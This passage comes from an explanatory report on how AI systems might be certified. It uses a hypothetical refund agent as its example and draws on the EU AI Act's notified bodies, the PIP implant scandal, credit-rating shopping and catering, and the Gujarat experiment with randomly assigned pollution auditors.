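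Suspension is such a heavy penalty that it is hard to use. A big certifier may have thousands of customers who would all need to move to another. It also pays fees to the accreditation body, which gives that body a milder version of the certifier's own conflict of interest. In the United States, a certifier can even switch to a rival accreditation body. EU law removes that option. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026), who all work for Germany's national accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that each member state has a single such body, which acts as a public authority and makes no profit. The UK also has just one, UKAS.

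### Accreditation bodies check one another

Until the end of 2025, IAF coordinated accreditation internationally for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) did so for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced both and launched its own Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, under which members accept one another's accreditations. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) now carries a notice that IAF ceased operations that day. Many certificates and company websites presumably still mention IAF, and for now that is no reason to distrust them.

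An accreditation body joins the arrangement by passing a peer evaluation. A team of assessors from other accreditation bodies visits it, checks its work against ISO/IEC 17011 and watches its staff assess a certifier. Representatives of the member bodies then decide whether to admit it. Under IAF and ILAC, evaluators returned at least every four years, and the members could suspend or expel a body that no longer met the requirements.

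Much of this happens in regional groups. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes one for Asia and the Pacific. According to IAAC's *International Recognition*, which explains the system for the Americas, the regional groups need recognition from the global body. The members of the global body are accreditation bodies and the groups they have formed, so someone who follows the refund agent's certificate upwards ends up among organisations that check each other, with no authority above them.

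There are decent reasons to trust such a circle. The evaluators know the work, and they have a stake in doing it properly because every member must accept the others' accreditations. If one member accredits anyone who pays, its certificates compete with everyone else's.

The reasons to doubt peer evaluation are about as good. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because each will later be evaluated, possibly by the same colleagues, and every member loses if the arrangement gets a bad reputation. Peer evaluation should also be much better at finding a member that departs from common practice than at finding a fault in the practice itself. If hardly any accreditation body employs people who know how to attack an AI agent, a visiting team from two others is unlikely to notice that this expertise is missing.

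### How the EU appoints its certifiers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds governments to the chain. For some high-risk AI systems it requires an assessment by a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Designation works like this:

1. The certifier applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It normally encloses an accreditation certificate, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as the preferred way to show competence.
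2. The authority checks the certifier against the Act's requirements.
3. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and specifies the types of AI system that the certifier may assess.
4. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object, or two months if the certifier has no accreditation.
5. If nobody objects, the certifier can start work as a notified body.

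A country may have several notifying authorities. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the German authorities that already handle medical devices, machinery or radio equipment were also to handle AI in those products, unless the government decided otherwise.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design such systems or sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it subcontracts. It must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

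The company being assessed still chooses and pays the notified body, but the Act makes it harder to shop around for a certifier than it is under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. The company must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about the approvals they refuse or withdraw. But the company could first talk informally to several notified bodies and then apply to the one that seemed most lenient.

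The assessment in the AI Act goes further than a management certificate. The notified body audits the company's quality management and also examines the technical documentation of the particular system. If the company's own tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run tests itself, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products, to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for this work, because the job involves more than auditing management. Accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore not enough to show that a certifier can judge an AI system.

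The national authority that oversees a notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence and, if the member state fails to act, can itself suspend or withdraw the designation. Designation is therefore ultimately subject to legal authority, but the accreditation certificate that most applicants rely on still comes from accreditation bodies that evaluate one another.

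### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most don't. The table gives the position after the amendments of July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
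| Other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that is itself such a product, where the product law requires outside assessment | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems below the high-risk threshold, such as the refund agent | Nobody | No assessment required |

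The refund agent is in the last row, so the EU route offers the retailer nothing. If the retailer bought a second agent to screen job applicants, the law would treat it as high-risk, but the seller would do the assessment. The retailer would then have a legally required document from the seller, whose claims it had reason to doubt. The document would be better than an advertisement, because a false declaration can bring penalties, but in ISO/IEC terms the assessment would be first-party.

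The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but legislators postponed them, mainly because the supporting harmonised standards were late. These standards set out the Act's broad requirements in technical terms, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. If the rest don't arrive before December 2027, makers of biometric systems won't be able to assess themselves and will all need a notified body at the same time.

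There may not be enough notified bodies to assess AI. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designations for AI might not start until early 2027, after further EU and national legislation. Probably no bodies, or almost none, have therefore been designated to assess AI so far. Team-NB argues that less than two years is too little time to designate the bodies and for them to assess all the medical devices that contain AI.

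The 2026 amendments are meant to ease the shortage. A certifier can apply once to cover both AI and, say, medical devices, where the product law has such a procedure. Bodies that already assess other regulated products may assess the AI in them for now, if somebody has checked their independence and AI competence. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for their products take effect.

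Systems on the market before the deadlines are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption could last decades for a lift controller, but an agent whose maker swaps the underlying model twice a year might lose it within months, depending on what counts as a significant change.

Jacobs and colleagues, writing before the amendments, criticized how the AI Act treats AI inside products, partly because it borrows its idea of risk from older product laws. If a product has never needed an outside assessment, adding AI to its safety functions doesn't make it high-risk under the Act, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. Some custom-made medical software is therefore not classed as high-risk, although an error in it could kill a patient. The amendments don't address this problem. They also move machinery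 out of the main regime. Jacobs and colleagues had cited machinery law as an example of one that partly filled the gap, because it required outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. The Commission must now write separate AI requirements for machines, to apply by August 2028.

Their other complaint was that many product laws let a notified body approve a product without auditing how the company manages quality. The amendments do help here, because they require a quality management assessment alongside the product assessment. This is the right fix for AI systems, which change often, because a test shows only how one version behaves, while the audit gives some reason to think that the company will test the next one.

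Agents appear in the new rules, in a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. One code covers "emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", so a notified body has to show competence in agents specifically before it can assess them. But the technology codes can only supplement a code for a regulated product or a biometric system. The refund agent's seller therefore couldn't hire a notified body for an AI Act assessment, even one with expertise in agents in medical devices.

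In one further exception, the European Commission is responsible for assessing a system that needs an outside assessment if the company built it on its own general-purpose model, subject to some exclusions. For those few products, the certifier is a public authority and the company cannot choose another.

### How a fraud got past a notified body

Notified bodies have assessed medical devices since the 1990s, and their best-known failure concerned breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body (Taylor Wessing, 2017). TÜV Rheinland was responsible for auditing PIP's quality system and examining the implants' design, but not for testing the implants that PIP produced.

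The design specified medical-grade silicone. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

According to the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. On the days of the visits, the factory matched its documents, which described a sound process. PIP's founder later told French police that he had ordered his staff to hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors came.

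Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud, because PIP was not buying enough of the approved silicone for the implants it made. A court in Frankenthal held in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, as CMS (2017) reports. But also in 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

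Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required, and the EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. But a certifier that never looks at the invoices is unlikely to come across such evidence.

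Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of a device, but left national courts to decide whether those users can sue them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017. In France the litigation went through several appeals, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The certifier was therefore liable to some victims but not others for the same work for the same manufacturer.

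A buyer of a certified AI system in Europe would face similar uncertainty. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have insurance but does not settle who can claim against them.

### What changed after the scandal

The PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU law on medical devices, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). One change was to how governments check notified bodies. Previously, each country supervised its own, and a certifier that failed in a strict country could seek designation in a lenient one. In 2013, assessors from the Commission and other member states began inspecting notified bodies jointly with the national authority. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from more than 70 to about 60 within a few years, as some gave up the work or lost their designation.

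The fall suggests that national authorities, working alone, had been approving certifiers that outsiders would have rejected. This supports using assessors who don't answer to the same employer. It is also relevant to peer evaluation, because the joint teams were made up of peers, although they worked with the Commission and followed a public scandal.

In 2013 the Commission also recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes. The later medical device law made surprise visits compulsory, though only once every five years.

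The AI Act adopts only some of these lessons. It provides for regular audits, at which the notified body may run further tests, but doesn't require surprise visits. It also doesn't set up its own joint inspections of certifiers. A certifier that applies to assess both medical devices and AI can go through the joint procedure under medical device law, but one that wants to assess only biometric systems will deal with a single national authority.

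PIP's trick would be easier with software. A seller could submit a refund agent for certification that runs on an expensive, reliable model, then supply customers with one that runs on a cheap model. The agent's name, screens and documentation could stay the same. The certifier could compare the seller's bills from the model's developer with the number of refund requests its agents handled, which would be the equivalent of checking PIP's silicone invoices. A surprise visit would also be easier, because the certifier could open an ordinary customer account and test the agent it received. These checks require little technical skill, but neither is a standard part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

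### Why Britain looked first at the people

All of these checks depend on auditors who know what to look for. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered this problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). It counted 524 companies in the UK selling AI assurance (audits, evaluations and related services), which together contributed about £1 billion to the economy. But buyers had no good way to judge the quality of these services. Some qualifications in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS.

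The department compared three remedies: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the methods that assurance firms use, and having UKAS accredit the firms. It decided that professional certification of individuals had the most potential in the near term and planned a consortium to develop it, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

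The department put accreditation second mainly because accreditation requires a standard that defines good work, and the standards for AI assurance were few and narrow. Firms also offer such different services that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write. The department thought that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible form for the time being, and noted the UKAS pilot for ISO/IEC 42001.

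The department had a similar worry about certifying methods. A government quality mark on one way of testing for bias might suggest that experts agreed on the method when they did not, and firms would then find it harder to switch to a better one. The department also objected to the cost, citing a survey of companies about Common Criteria certificates for IT security. These certificates took six months to a year on average to obtain, and many firms had opted out because of the expense.

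The case for starting with individual auditors is fairly strong while methods are changing this fast. A capable auditor can try this month's attacks on the refund agent, whereas an accredited procedure may be two years old. An auditor who could lose their professional registration also has a reason to resist a manager who wants to keep a client happy, as a licensed accountant does. That protection would take time to establish, because the department considered it premature to set up a regulator for the profession.

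But a qualified auditor may still not get the information an audit needs. The roadmap itself reports that assurance firms struggle to get information from the companies they assess, because of commercial secrecy or lack of interest. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors may have been well qualified, but they announced their visits in advance and didn't ask to see the invoices.

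## Credit ratings: competing certifiers chosen and paid by the seller

The AI Act requires a company to declare that it has not submitted the same system to a second notified body. Bond markets before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen without such a rule. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds hires a credit rating agency, usually Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch, to judge how likely it is to repay. The agency publishes a grade from AAA down to D, for default, and investors can read it for free.

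Rating agencies used to charge investors, but switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let subscribers pass ratings around, as Becker and Milbourn explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most bonds, so rating a $500 million bond could cost $212,500. A high grade is worth far more than that to the issuer because it makes borrowing cheaper. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain grade, and insurers have to hold less capital against such bonds. The issuer who pays for the rating therefore wants a high grade, while investors want an accurate one.

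### Ratings of mortgage securities

In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the income from them in slices, called tranches. Losses hit the junior tranches first, which protected the senior ones. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) repeated the process with pools of existing debt, often including tranches of mortgage pools. Banks wanted the top-rated (AAA) tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accepted the lowest interest on it.

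*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how a bank negotiated with a rating agency. The bank proposed a structure and stayed in close touch with the agency's analysts. If the analysts wanted a smaller AAA tranche, the bank argued with them and might mention another agency's early view. If that failed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract, and investors would never learn of the rating. The agency typically got its full fee only if the bank used the rating.

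A few banks also brought in most of the work. Twelve banks accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The bank went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings it wanted.

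The ratings failed on a large scale. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities that had been rated AAA.

### Certifier shopping: honest opinions, filtered by the seller

Ratings can come out too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose the refund agent's true safety score is 70, the pass mark is 75, and each certifier's result is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single certifier passes the agent only if its error is at least one standard deviation in the seller's favour, which happens about 16% of the time. If the seller hires three certifiers with independent errors and shows buyers only the best result, the chance of a pass is

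$$1-(0.841)^3 \approx 40\%.$$

With ten certifiers it is 82%, even though none of them has lowered its standards. Independent errors make a combined verdict more reliable when buyers see every result, but when the seller picks which result to show, they give the seller more chances of getting a wrongly favorable one.

In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why ratings went wrong when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain a recent problem. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that the assets had become more complex. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased but imperfect forecast of an asset's value. The issuer sees the forecasts and decides which to publish, and investors take the published ones at face value, without allowing for the unpublished ones.

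For a simple asset, the forecasts nearly agree, so hiding one gains the issuer little, and publishing several reassures investors, who dislike uncertainty. As assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more, and at some point the issuer gains more from publishing only the highest one than from reassuring investors. If the certifiers' errors in scoring the refund agent had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of three scores would be a pass about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be a pass 67% of the time. AI agents are new and testers disagree about how to test them, so the errors are probably large.

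More competition therefore makes published ratings less informative if the agencies' errors are large, the issuer can hide results, and buyers don't correct for the hiding. Requiring issuers to disclose every engagement, including those they abandoned, removes the second condition and makes the third much less likely.

If the scores are public too, the buyer can average the three. The average has a standard deviation of only 2.9 points and reaches 75 about 4% of the time, so three certifiers are much better than one. If the seller must disclose only whom it hired, a buyer who sees three certifiers and a single score of 76 can assume that the other two scores were lower. The best of three scores exceeds the true score by 4.2 points on average, so a buyer who knows nothing else should read the 76 as about 72. A seller whose other scores were nearly as good would then want to publish them.

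The duty would also have to cover repeat attempts and informal previews. A seller that takes one certifier's test three times, with independent random errors each time, gains as much as one that hires three certifiers.

### Catering: the certifier softens its opinion

Disclosure helps much less against catering, in which a certifier gives a better result than it believes is accurate in order to win or keep the business. Suppose each certifier adds 2 points to please the seller. The table shows the chance that the refund agent, whose true score is 70, reaches the pass mark of 75.

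| What the buyer sees | Honest certifiers | Certifiers that add 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier's result | 16% | 27% |
| The best of three | 40% | 62% |
| The average of all three | 4% | 15% |

Publishing everything still removes the effect of shopping, but averaging doesn't remove the extra 2 points, because they are in every score.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines both mechanisms in one model. An investment is equally likely to be good, in which case it never defaults, or bad, in which case it defaults with probability $p$. An agency gets a private signal of the investment's quality, which is correct with probability $e$. The issuer sees the agency's report and pays the fee $f$ only if the issuer decides to publish it. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. The rest are trusting, perhaps because they manage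 other people's money and their pay depends little on the results.

An agency that sees a bad signal can still report that the investment is good. Investors catch it only if the investment really is bad and then defaults, which has probability $ep$. If being caught costs the agency $R$ in future profits, it does better to inflate the rating when

$$f > e\,p\,R.$$

Griffin and colleagues give $500,000 as an apparently typical fee for rating a new CDO. At that fee, if the agency's assessment of an investment is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, the agency stays honest only if it has more than about $2.8 million in future profits to lose. If a boom cuts the default rate to 5%, that threshold rises to more than $11 million. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in good times, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting.

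If both agencies are honest, adding a second lets the issuer shop for a good rating. With signals that are right 90% of the time, a bad investment gets at least one good report 19% of the time, up from 10% with a single agency. The issuer publishes the good report, hides the bad one, and sells to trusting investors at a price that sophisticated investors refuse to pay. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two honest agencies serve the market worse than one. The result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, because the issuer gains nothing by shopping if nobody is fooled. If the agencies inflate their ratings regardless of what they see, having two is no better than having one.

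The other effect can favour competition, because a second agency lowers the fee that each can charge. If the fee falls below $epR$, agencies that would have inflated their ratings become honest. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, even with some shopping. But competition also reduces future profits, and therefore $R$. In a two-period version of the model, where $R$ is the profit from the second period, the fee and the penalty shrink together, so competition does not make agencies more honest and a single agency is always better.

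Bolton and colleagues propose two main changes. The issuer would pay before seeing the rating, so the agency isn't rewarded for a favourable one, and the agency would publish every rating it produces, so the issuer can't shop for the best one. Requiring the issuer to buy ratings from both agencies would have the same benefits. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues also want somebody to oversee the agencies' methods.

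### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition affected ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had long dominated this market, but Fitch expanded quickly from the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to compare what Moody's and S&P did in industries where Fitch grew a lot and where it grew little, controlling for general trends and fixed differences between industries.

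Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter statistical controls. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. The link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded was about a third weaker in industries where competition among rating agencies was high than where it was low. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, companies in the lower, speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the higher grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

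Ratings shopping can't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all US public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid ratings from the other two. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the older agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, because it left them with less future business to lose.

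This evidence is not conclusive, because Fitch's market share did not vary randomly across industries. Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations, such as Fitch growing fastest in booming industries, and found little support for them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect is in corporate bonds, and perhaps whether it exists at all.

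Uninvited ratings are one way to limit shopping. The agencies could rate corporate bonds uninvited because listed companies publish their accounts, but with mortgage securities, the bank could prevent this by withholding the data. The refund agent falls between these two cases. A certifier could open a customer account and attack the agent without the seller's help, if the terms of service allow it, but it couldn't see the logs or the instructions.

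### Shopping or catering in CDOs

Griffin and colleagues tried to distinguish the two mechanisms in the market where the ratings failed worst. They studied 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion in AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85% of the AAA money. Where both gave a rating and at least one gave AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96% of the money.

Investors valued the second opinion enough to accept a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on deals with both ratings. This was worth roughly $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, about three times the fee.

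Deals with two AAA ratings did worse than deals with one. With controls for the year, the type of deal and the yield, the odds of formal default were 63% lower for a deal with only one of the two ratings than for a deal with both. If the agencies were honest and issuers merely shopped for ratings, deals with both should have done better, because a deal with one rating may have failed to get the other.

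Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite, that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. But their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and covered the securities inside CDOs. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010, so their result is probably the better guide to how CDOs performed. However, only about 11% of the deals had just one of the two ratings, and those deals may have differed in ways the study did not control for.

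The most telling evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which both agencies' detailed assumptions were available. On the same deal, their estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet the agencies nearly always arrived at the same AAA rating.

They did this by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P allowed a tranche about 7 points larger than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's exceeded its model by about 3.5 points.

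The CDOs that received generous adjustments later suffered larger downgrades. They should have held up well if the agencies had good reasons to overrule their models, such as a skilled manager running the deal. S&P also later downgraded more severely than Moody's did on the deals whose contents it had originally judged to be riskier. The analysts seem to have returned to what their models had originally indicated. This looks much more like catering than honest disagreement, although catering depends on shopping, since an agency has no reason to match a lenient rival unless the issuer can leave.

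These two mechanisms do not explain the whole failure. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that underestimated how likely borrowers are to default together in a weak economy. Honest agencies using such models would also have issued wrong ratings, and disclosing every engagement would not have corrected them.

A retailer that is offered a refund agent with two certificates should therefore ask whether the second certifier knew the first one's result. If it did, its agreement is weak evidence. Certifiers could avoid this by submitting their results before they see each other's.

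### The case for competition

A single certifier would end shopping, but if it were lenient, mistaken or too close to the largest sellers, every certificate would be affected and buyers would have no other certifier to compare it with. Competing certifiers can also specialise, for example in payment fraud or data leaks. Buyers can punish a bad certifier only if they have another to turn to, so in some economic models competition makes reputation matter more.

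There is some evidence that competition can improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance company ratings, which became more informative when a second agency arrived, and on stock analysts, whose forecasts benefit from competition. Investors who use stock analysts' work pay for it indirectly, and the forecasts can soon be checked against events. Bond ratings can take much longer to check, because a bond may not mature until 20 years after its first rating. Griffin and colleagues mention a study in which competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, improved S&P's ratings.

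This suggests that competition among certifiers helps when they compete for buyers' approval and harms when they compete for sellers' approval. A refund agent that pays fraudsters will usually do so within weeks, so buyers could learn which certifiers to trust much faster than bond investors can. But they would need to hear about one another's losses, and a retailer has little reason to reveal that its refund agent is easy to defraud.

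### What SEC oversight has changed

Rating agencies now have a public inspector, which most certifiers don't. A 2006 law requires agencies to register with the SEC if they want their ratings to count for regulatory purposes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the crisis, required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and publish a summary of its findings. SEC rules bar the analysts who decide ratings from discussing fees, and bar an agency from rating a security if it advised the issuer on the design. Agencies must also publish their track records.

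The SEC has imposed fines for conduct very like catering. In 2015 S&P paid the SEC more than $58 million over ratings of commercial mortgage securities. S&P had told investors it was using one method when it was using another, and after losing business it had promoted looser criteria with misleading research. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million because sales staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security. Both cases concerned conduct after the crisis, so the rules hadn't ended the temptation, but the conduct was detected. In 2024 six agencies paid a total of more than $49 million for failing to keep employees' work messages, which are where an inspector would look for this kind of pressure.

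Some evidence suggests that oversight also works more broadly. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

In the annual examinations, SEC staff can check whether an agency followed its own method, but they can't require a better one because the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The staff's summaries regularly report that agencies departed from their own procedures but don't name the agencies, so investors can't tell which ratings to trust less. The three largest agencies still issue more than 90% of ratings, although smaller ones have gained market share in mortgage securities.

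The issuer still chooses and pays the agency. Congress asked the SEC to study having someone else assign agencies to new structured securities, an idea researchers had already begun testing on environmental auditors in Gujarat. The SEC reported in 2012 but never adopted such a system. It did address ratings shopping indirectly, by requiring an agency hired to rate a structured security to list the deal on a website open to other registered agencies. The issuer must give those agencies the same data so that they can publish their own ratings. Few have done so, since nobody pays them for it. Investors can't use the website, so they still don't see which agencies an issuer approached and dropped.

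Issuers may also have started shopping for ratings earlier in the process. In a student thesis, Owlett (2016) repeated part of the CDO study with post-crisis data and found many more deals with a single rating and fewer disagreements between Moody's and S&P. He suggests that issuers had begun to sound out the agencies in informal conversations before hiring one. A rule that covers only signed contracts would miss those conversations.

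## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund

Sellers can't shop for a lenient certifier if somebody else chooses it. The SEC considered this arrangement for credit ratings but never adopted it. In 2009 and 2010, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it with auditors who measure factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors filed far fewer false reports under the new arrangement, and that the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

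### How factories bought clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air emissions and wastewater, and send the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator certified every audit team and had to recertify it every two years. Each team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

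A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Factories under this system paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

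A retailer could look for the same clue. If a certificate for a refund agent costs less than the computing time for the tests it describes, somebody has probably skipped some of them.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They started with 633 factories that seemed to be subject to the audit rule and randomly assigned half of those in each region to a new system. They then removed factories that turned out to be exempt from both groups, which left 473 factories, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

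Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. The factory had to use that auditor, even after a bad report, so auditors had little to gain from a reputation for leniency.

A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they found. The fee was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

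Technical staff from engineering colleges then went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. If an auditor invented the figures for ten visits, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat, the chance of escaping every check would be

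$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%.$$

An accreditation body that watches two of a certifier's 200 audits a year checks a much smaller share, and the certifier knows when it is being watched.

In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They calculated how far each auditor's readings differed from the repeat measurements, averaged over the pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

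### Fewer false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. Those factories' auditors didn't know this could happen. The researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Their regression estimates imply the following rates.

| Share of readings above the legal limit | Old system | New system |
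|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations missing from the reports | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The difference in true violations is less certain and may be partly due to chance.

The reports on soot and dust from boilers, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, show how auditors cheated. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% were above it. Of the repeat measurements, 19% fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. Auditors had apparently been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Some still did under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings fell in the band, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

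A scheme owner could look for a similar cluster of certified agents' scores just above the pass mark. Such a cluster wouldn't prove cheating, because sellers may honestly repair an agent until it passes and then stop. In Gujarat, only the repeat measurements ruled out the innocent explanation.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new system, so the improvement can't be due to the new system using better auditors.

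The Gujarat results are a problem for any scheme that relies mainly on accreditation, which treats competence and impartiality as lasting qualities of a firm. The same certified firms were fairly truthful under one contract and much less so under another. An assessor who visited their offices would have found the same staff and equipment in both cases.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very high readings at factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings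 were genuine, because those factories had records of breaking the rules.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The worst polluters cut their pollution but those slightly over the limit mostly didn't, which makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or had a factory's power cut off in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% where they were more than ten times the limit.

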